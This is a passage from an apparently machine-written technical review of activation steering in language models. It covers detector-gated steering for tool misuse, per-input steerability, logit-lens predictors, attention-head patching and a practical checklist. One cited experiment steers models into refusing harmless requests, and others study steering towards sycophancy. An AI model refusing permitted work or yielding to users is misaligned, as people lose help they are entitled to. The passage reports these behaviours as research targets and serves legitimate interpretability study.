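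Kirin's results are similar. A probe that read the reasoning up to the final answer line raised accuracy on the accepted 70% of answers to 92.6%, compared with 88.4% for a baseline that used features like length and confidence. The earlier probe, which read only the first 48 tokens, gave no measurable improvement once four complete answers were available to compare.

### Steering only when a detector fires

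A detector can also limit the damage from steering by switching it on only when an error is likely. Suppose a fraction $e$ of answers is wrong, and steering corrects a fraction $c$ of the wrong answers and spoils a fraction $d$ of the correct ones. If the detector fires on a fraction $s$ of the wrong answers and $f$ of the correct ones, and steering works equally well whether or not it fires, the gain is

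$$s\,e\,c-f\,(1-e)\,d$$

With Liu's mean-difference steering, about 35% of answers are wrong before steering. Steering corrects 32% of the wrong answers but spoils 17.4% of the right ones, so steering every answer gives a gain of almost exactly zero. Steering only the answers that a detector flags as wrong would gain about 9 points if the detector flagged 90% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. If it flagged 60% of wrong answers and 45% of right ones, which is roughly what an AUROC of 0.61 allows, the gain would be only 1.6 points.

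When Liu tried this on 300 questions, the changes ranged from −3.0 to +2.7 points, and none was significant. The probe was trained on finished responses but applied to unfinished ones. It predicted a wrong answer at 93% of the tokens, so the basic version of the gate was open almost all the time.

In *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools*, Ke, Yin and colleagues (2026) studied models that could call external tools such as search engines. The models sometimes called a tool when none applied, or failed to call one they needed. A detector predicted these two errors before the model had written anything, with AUROCs of about 0.90 to 1.00. It used the activations of a small number of feed-forward units at the last prompt token.

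They found the steering directions separately, from the mean difference between correct and failed responses in each layer. For the predicted error $f$, with detector score $p_f$, threshold $\tau_f$ and direction $d_f$, the output $m$ of a feed-forward network becomes

$$m' = \begin{cases} m+\alpha_f\,\gamma\,d_f & \text{if } p_f>\tau_f\\ m & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $\gamma$ adjusts the push to the scale of the layer. The two errors have their own detectors and directions, and the check for unnecessary calls comes first.

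Across six models with up to 14 billion parameters, the average rate of unnecessary tool calls fell from 0.131 to 0.026. The share of correct calls when a tool was necessary rose from 0.689 to 0.831. Steering every prompt also reduced some unnecessary calls, but it made the models worse at using tools when they needed them.

It was important to keep detection and control separate. Changing the units the detector relied on worked no better than changing control units, and random sets of units detected the errors almost as well as the selected ones. The steering directions, however, clearly outperformed random directions.

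This success doesn't show that a gate would fix the medical errors. Whether to call a tool is a single decision at a known point, and every unnecessary call needs the same correction. Ke and colleagues also studied calls with wrong arguments, where the right correction differs from case to case. They detected these with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.90, but only after the model had written the call. They used the detector to check calls before execution, not to steer the model.

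## Predicting which directions and inputs will respond

A steering vector can have a positive average effect even if it shifts behaviour the wrong way on many individual inputs. Suppose steering raises the preference for the intended answer by 2 on 60 of 100 questions and lowers it by 1 on the other 40. The average effect is a rise of 0.8, so the vector seems to work despite the 40 failures. If researchers could predict which inputs will respond, they could steer only those. Predicting which directions will work would also let them skip full experiments on the rest.

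### How often steering goes the wrong way

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, measured the effect separately for each input. They computed mean-difference vectors in the same way as Panickssery and colleagues, for 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions, and tested them on Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. For each question they took the model's score for the intended answer $y_+$, before conversion to a probability, and subtracted its score for the other answer $y_-$:

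$$m = \text{score}(y_+) - \text{score}(y_-)$$

They steered at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to the seven values of $m$. The slope of this line is the question's "steerability". If $m$ rises steadily from −3 at the lowest strength to 3 at the highest, the steerability is 2. A negative slope means steering pushes the model away from the intended answer.

In several datasets, almost half of the questions had negative slopes. Random word choice can't explain this, because the scores involve no sampling. But a negative slope doesn't always change the answer. If the intended answer's score leads by 10 and steering reduces the lead to 8, the model still gives the intended answer.

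In datasets that responded well to steering, the slopes usually clustered around one positive value. Datasets that responded poorly often had two clusters, sometimes with one below zero, so the average slope was not typical of either cluster.

A preference for particular answer tokens explained part of the variation. Tan and colleagues had randomised which letter marked the intended answer, so the vectors should not have favoured either letter. Even so, steering worked better when the intended answer was "B" in a dataset on corrigibility, and when it was "A" in one on whether the model identifies itself as a language model. When the answers were "Yes" and "No", steering towards "Yes" was generally easier.

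The answer letter changes the slope, so the same push has a larger effect on some questions than on others. This differs from a model's usual tendency to choose one letter too often, which raises $m$ by the same amount at every strength, so adjusting the scores can correct it. Balancing the data can remove the letter from the vector, but it can't make the model respond equally to both letters. In some datasets the answer tokens explained much of the variation in slopes, while in others most of it remained unexplained.

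Tan and colleagues also added instructions to the prompts that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Datasets that responded well without these instructions usually responded well with them, with rank correlations of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. (A rank correlation compares the order of two sets of values.) The vectors tended to transfer less well when the instructions changed the unsteered model's behaviour more, though this relationship was weak. Poor transfer could still be a problem in practice, since people often steer a model towards behaviour it doesn't normally show.

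The datasets that responded well in one model also tended to respond well in the other, with a rank correlation of 0.77, or 0.59 with the added instructions. Tan and colleagues conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. If steering fails on a dataset in one model, it may therefore fail in another, but the cause could be either the behaviour or badly written questions.

### Two measures from the contrast pairs

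Braun and colleagues found the same unreliability with all seven of their prompt types. They also found two properties of the training activations that correlate with more reliable steering, and Braun's 2026 thesis examines both further.

The first is how well the contrast pairs agree on a direction. If $d_i$ is the activation difference within pair $i$ and $v$ is the average difference, one way to measure agreement is the average cosine:

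$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{d_i \cdot v}{\lVert d_i\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

When the pairs point in very different directions, their average is a compromise that may suit few of them.

The second is how well the two groups of activations separate along the steering vector. If $m_+$ and $m_-$ are the groups' average positions along $v$, and $s$ is the typical spread within a group, this is

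$$\text{separation} = \frac{m_+ - m_-}{s}$$

The two measures can disagree. Suppose the activations differ only in their position along the vector, with one pair at 10 and 8 and another at 2 and 0. Both differences are 2 in the same direction, so agreement is perfect. But the groups, {10, 2} and {8, 0}, overlap. The gap between their means is 2 and the spread within each is 4, so the separation is only 0.5.

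Both measures need only activations that researchers have already recorded, but a confound can raise their values. In the earlier toy dataset where the intended answer was always "A", every pair had the difference (6, 2), so agreement was 1. Balancing the letters gives half the pairs (6, 2) and the other half (−6, 2). The average becomes (0, 2), which is a better steering vector, but agreement falls to $2/\sqrt{40} \approx 0.32$. Comparing agreement therefore makes sense only between datasets with the same format and balance.

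Sadeghi and Becker's results for truthfulness in Gemma show that poor separation isn't enough reason to discard a vector either. The two measures are most useful for ranking behaviours, and they can't identify which inputs will respond.

### Reading the answer at each layer

Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, proposes a test for both the concept and the layer. It applies to prompts with a one-token answer, such as "Paris is the capital of", where the answer is "France". The main score is the accuracy of the logit lens. If $U$ is the model's final scoring step, the score for $N$ prompts with activations $h_i$ at layer $\ell$ and correct answers $t_i$ is

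$$A_{\text{lin}}(\ell) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[\text{top token of } U(h_i) = t_i\right]$$

If the correct answer ranks first for 30 of 100 prompts, the score is 0.30. Billa calls this linear accessibility. It requires no training.

A second score allows for information in a form that the final scoring step can't read. A small neural network $f$ learns a correction to the activation from 80% of the prompts, and the same scoring step then reads the result:

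$$A_{\text{mlp}}(\ell) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[\text{top token of } U(h_i + f(h_i)) = t_i\right]$$

The two scores define three regimes:

| Nonlinear score | Linear score | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | No steering method will work |
| High | Low | Mean-difference steering will fail, but a nonlinear method might work |
| High | High | Mean-difference steering will work |

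Billa tested five kinds of task on Gemma 2 2B: arithmetic, geography, sequences such as the days of the week, word changes such as opposites, and analogies. The linear score was zero for all five up to layer 15, then rose sharply between about layers 18 and 24. The nonlinear score rose much earlier for some tasks. By layer 5, the network could find the next item in a sequence 91% of the time.

Billa reports that all five tasks had nonlinear scores above 0.7 at layer 15, which would put them in the middle regime, but the detailed results contradict this for word changes and analogies. Their nonlinear scores never exceeded 0.65 and didn't reach 0.5 until layers 19 and 20.

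A steering demonstration fits the prediction better. Billa computed the mean difference between prompts with the answer "Paris" and prompts with the answer "London", then added it to the London prompts. The text didn't change at layer 13, where the linear score was zero, but at layer 22, where the score was 0.20, the model placed Big Ben in "the heart of Paris, France".

According to Billa, steering works when the final scoring step turns the added direction into a higher score for the intended token. This assumes that the layers between the intervention and the final step change the direction little, so it should hold best near the end of the model. The linear score resembles the output score for SAE features, but computing it requires no intervention.

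### How well accessibility predicts steering

To compare concepts fairly, Billa built families of prompts with the same format and two possible answers, such as "Europe" and "Asia" or "hot" and "cold". For each family, the highest linear score at any layer served to predict the largest rise in the target word's probability. The table gives the rank correlations:

| Model | All families | Only families with a linear score above 0.1 |
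|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.86 | 0.50 (9 families) |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.86 | 0.52 (12 families) |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.86 | 0.93 (10 families) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.90 | 0.86 (13 families) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.91 | 0.84 (14 families) |

The first column includes many concepts that the model can neither read out nor steer towards, which raises the correlation. The second column excludes most of them, and the prediction becomes much weaker in two of the five models. When Billa compared the original, less uniform tasks, the correlation was only 0.18, so the score may not be good for comparing concepts with different prompt formats.

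Billa suggests that steering will have a negligible effect if the highest linear score is below 0.05, and will probably work if it is above 0.1. The published results for Gemma 2 2B support the first rule better than the second. All eight families below 0.05 with a steering result gained less than 1 percentage point. Of the 12 above 0.1, only seven gained at least 5 points. Parity, for example, had a linear score of 0.27 but gained only 0.6 points. The parity direction hardly promoted the word "odd", which ranked below 13,000th among the tokens it promoted.

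The score also helps to choose a layer. On Gemma, steering at the layer with the highest linear score worked as well as steering at the best layer, or nearly as well, for four of the five tasks. For geography, the highest score was at the last layer, where steering did almost nothing, but excluding that layer fixed this. The much simpler rule of always steering at the next-to-last layer did nearly as well, achieving 79% to 100% of the best possible effect. A trained probe was far less useful, because it separated the target from other answers with over 93% accuracy at every layer, including those where steering had no effect.

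The nonlinear score is harder to trust. On geography, the network with the corrected activation answered every prompt correctly, while the model answered only 60% correctly. The network may have learned some of the answers during training instead of finding them in the activation. Nadaf's comparison with shuffled answers addresses this problem, and a similar control would make the middle regime more convincing.

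Nadaf's results also limit the rule of giving up on a concept when its linear score is low, because steering could make Llama 3.1 8B name capitals that the logit lens rarely found. Nadaf's vector represented the task of naming a capital, whereas Billa's vectors push towards one particular answer. A low score is therefore a reason to drop a vector if it is meant to promote a given word, but not if it is meant to change what the model does. Raj's vectors for behaviours such as sycophancy also worked best around the middle of three of the four models, where Billa's single-word vectors failed.

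### The usable range of steering strength

A direction can work at one strength and fail at another. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, mapped these ranges for 150 concepts and 50 prompts in three models with 1.7 to 3 billion parameters. The concepts ranged from using emojis to adopting the persona of a lawyer. They tested mean differences at 45 strengths and probe weights at 18, which gave 1.4 million responses. A language model sorted these into three outcomes:

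- understeered, if the response was coherent but lacked the concept;
- successful, if it answered the prompt coherently and included the concept;
- oversteered, if it no longer answered the prompt coherently.

As steering strength increased, success became more common, then less common as responses began to break down. The position and width of the successful range varied greatly between concepts. For some concepts, a small increase took the model from no visible effect to incoherence, while others had a wide usable range. Prompts had a smaller effect.

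Some of the variation between concepts may come from differences in vector length, since a longer vector moves the activation further at the same multiplier. Raj's relative strength would correct for this, but it wouldn't help with a concept whose usable range is very narrow.

Surface features such as emojis and punctuation were the hardest to control. Steering with the mean difference succeeded in 9% to 12% of attempts on these features, compared with 20% to 30% for tone, personas and topics. These rates average over all strengths, including many that were far too weak or too strong, so a well-chosen strength succeeds more often.

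### Predicting the outcome from the first few tokens

Fan and colleagues then tried to predict the outcome without generating the whole response. They steered the model for the first six tokens, then ran the same tokens through it without steering. Because the text was identical, any difference between the two sets of activations came from the steering vector. They measured how far the activations moved, and how closely the direction of that movement matched the vector, at several layers and tokens. A classifier made of many small decision trees used these measurements, along with the vector's length and the steering strength, to predict which of the three outcomes would occur.

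They measured performance by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three outcomes. The table gives the results for mean-difference steering, with 30 of the 150 concepts kept out of training:

| Model | Familiar concepts | Unseen concepts | Unseen concepts, vector length and strength only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.64 |

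The last column shows how well the classifier predicts without the activations. Including them raises its score by 8 to 17 points. For steering with probe weights, the full classifier scored 0.65 to 0.69 on unseen concepts.

The classifier was best at predicting incoherence, correctly identifying 87% to 93% of oversteered responses. It was least reliable on successful responses, labelling 20% to 37% of them as understeered. It is therefore safer to use it to rule out steering strengths than to confirm that one works.

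Fan and colleagues also used it to order the strengths to try on each prompt. They generated full responses for up to 20 of the most promising strengths and stopped at the first success. This method found a working strength about 98% as often as testing all of them and generated about 11% as many tokens. It generated about 40% as many tokens as testing from weakest to strongest and stopping at the first success. Someone still has to judge the full responses.

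### Choosing components by their effect on the response

All of these methods try to predict the effect of steering indirectly. An alternative is to measure how much each part of the model affects the response, then steer the parts with the largest effects. *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation* (Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues, 2026) does this for attention heads. The method suits qualities such as verse, which can't be detected from any single token.

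The method starts with two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "Talk in prose. What is time?" and "Talk in verse. What is time?", and the model's responses to both. It then runs the model on the prose prompt while replacing one head's output with its value from the verse prompt. The score for head $Z$ compares the probabilities of the two complete responses:

$$\text{IE}(Z) = \log p(r_{\text{verse}} \mid Z \text{ patched}) - \log p(r_{\text{prose}} \mid Z \text{ patched})$$

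Suppose that before any patching, the log-probabilities are −120 for the verse response and −40 for the prose one, a difference of −80. If patching one head changes them to −115 and −42, the difference rises by 7 to −73. If patching another head raises the difference by only 1, the first head ranks higher. This stage doesn't require a judge, and the model doesn't have to generate a new response for each head.

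Measuring every head this way takes many runs, so the researchers also tested a faster approximation. It uses the gradient of the score to estimate each head's effect, and needs only two forward runs and one backward run for all the heads. A third version sets each head's output to zero instead of patching it.

They used 50 prompt pairs for each of three tasks:

- making the model refuse harmless requests;
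- making its feedback more critical when the user likes the work;
- making it answer in verse instead of prose.

The models were Qwen 1.5 14B, OLMo 2 13B and SOLAR 10.7B. For each ranking, the researchers steered the top heads with three methods, at 12 fractions of the heads and 10 strengths. A response counted as a success only if a judge model gave it the highest rating for concept, relevance and fluency. The second column below averages the published results for mean-difference steering alone:

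| How the heads were ranked | Success rate, all steering methods | Success rate, mean difference only |
|---|---|---|
| Patching | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Accuracy of a linear probe | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Random choice | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| Setting each head to zero | 0.26 | 0.41 |

The gradient approximation also averaged 0.40 over all steering methods. With the mean difference, patching beat the probe ranking in eight of nine combinations of model and task. Over all three steering methods, patching won 18 of 27 comparisons, tied three and lost six. One of the losses was for verse on Qwen, where the probe ranking scored 0.45 and patching 0.20 when the researchers overwrote each head's output with an average value. Patching has a fairly clear advantage for mean-difference steering, but Sankaranarayanan and colleagues' claim that their method "consistently outperforms" probes is too strong.

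These averages include many poor settings, and a practitioner would use only the best one. On Qwen, steering every head at a strength of 1, which requires no ranking, succeeded on 94% of prompts for refusal, 100% for critical feedback and 94% for verse. A good ranking lets researchers edit fewer heads but doesn't necessarily make steering more successful.

The results also come from the same prompts that the researchers used to rank the heads and compute the vectors. On new datasets, success fell to 10% to 30% for critical feedback, and was 40% to 80% for refusal and 20% to 80% for verse. The researchers tested only the best patching method on the new datasets, so it is unclear whether its advantage over probes holds there.

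Patching one head at a time can also miss heads that only work together. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) points out that the effect measured by activation patching includes interactions between components. Suppose two heads produce verse only when both have their verse values. Patching either one alone would do nothing, so both would rank low, even though steering them together would produce verse.

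### Overlapping concepts

Even a perfect measurement of a direction might not predict its effect on every input. Under the Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis, proposed in May 2026, overlap between concepts makes some variation in steering unavoidable.

For example, suppose the direction for politeness overlaps with the direction for agreeing with the user, with a cosine of 0.6. A push of 5 towards politeness then also moves the activation by 3 towards agreement. If the model gives in to the user once agreement passes 10, the same push will make it give in on an input that starts at 8 but not on one that starts at 2.

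Researchers could remove the part of the vector that points towards agreement. In this example, that would reduce the push towards politeness from 5 to 3.2. But if a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, their directions can't all be at right angles, so removing every overlap may leave no vector to steer with.

If this is right, checks on the vector alone can't fully predict the outcome, because it also depends on where each input starts. This would help explain why the answer tokens account for only part of the variation that Tan and colleagues found. Fan and colleagues' classifier can still pick up some of the differences between inputs, because it uses activations from the steered prompt itself.

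### Which predictions hold for new concepts and models

The predictors differ in how much computation they need and how widely researchers have tested them:

| Predictor | What it needs | Test on new concepts | Test on new models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement and separation (Braun and colleagues) | Recorded activations | Correlation across datasets | Main results from one model |
| Linear accessibility (Billa) | One run per prompt | Same families used throughout | Thresholds from three models checked on two others |
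| First few tokens (Fan and colleagues) | Short steered runs and a trained classifier | 30 unseen concepts | None reported |
| Patching (Sankaranarayanan and colleagues) | Patched runs or a gradient estimate | New prompts for the same tasks | Repeated from scratch in each of three models |

Fan and colleagues provide the best test on new concepts, and Billa provides the best test on new models. Billa's linear scores from Qwen2.5 1.5B had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the steering effects in Llama 3.1 8B, so researchers can screen concepts on a small model first. But Billa tested both models on the same concepts, all of which had one-word answers.

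None of the predictors has passed a test on new concepts in a new model, and the largest model in any of these studies has 14 billion parameters. The angle between a detector and a control direction has already failed to predict steerability, so even a plausible geometric measure needs this kind of test before anyone relies on it. For now, the predictors are better used to choose what to test first than to replace testing.

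### Cheap checks before a full experiment

The following order starts with the checks that need the least computation:

1. **Check the contrast pairs.** Balance the answer tokens, then compute agreement and separation on held-out pairs. Low values are a reason to inspect the examples or split the behaviour into narrower ones, but not to reject the direction.
2. **Run the logit lens if the goal is a particular word.** If the linear score stays below 0.05 at every layer, a mean-difference vector is unlikely to promote that word. Otherwise, start with the layer that has the highest score, excluding the last. Skip this check for broader behaviours and compare several layers by steering instead.
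3. **Steer about 50 held-out inputs in both directions.** For multiple-choice questions, compute the slope for each input and report the share of negative slopes separately for each answer token. If 20 of 50 slopes are negative, the true share is probably between 26% and 54%, which is precise enough to reveal a serious problem.
4. **Generate a few tokens at several strengths.** Drop any strength that already produces repetition or nonsense. A trained classifier could rule out more, but training one requires thousands of labelled responses, so it is worthwhile only for people who steer the same model often.
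5. **Generate full responses for a small sample.** Include prompts in the format where the steering will be used, since success on multiple-choice questions may not carry over. If the behaviour changes on most of them without much damage, the direction is worth testing with the full set of controls.
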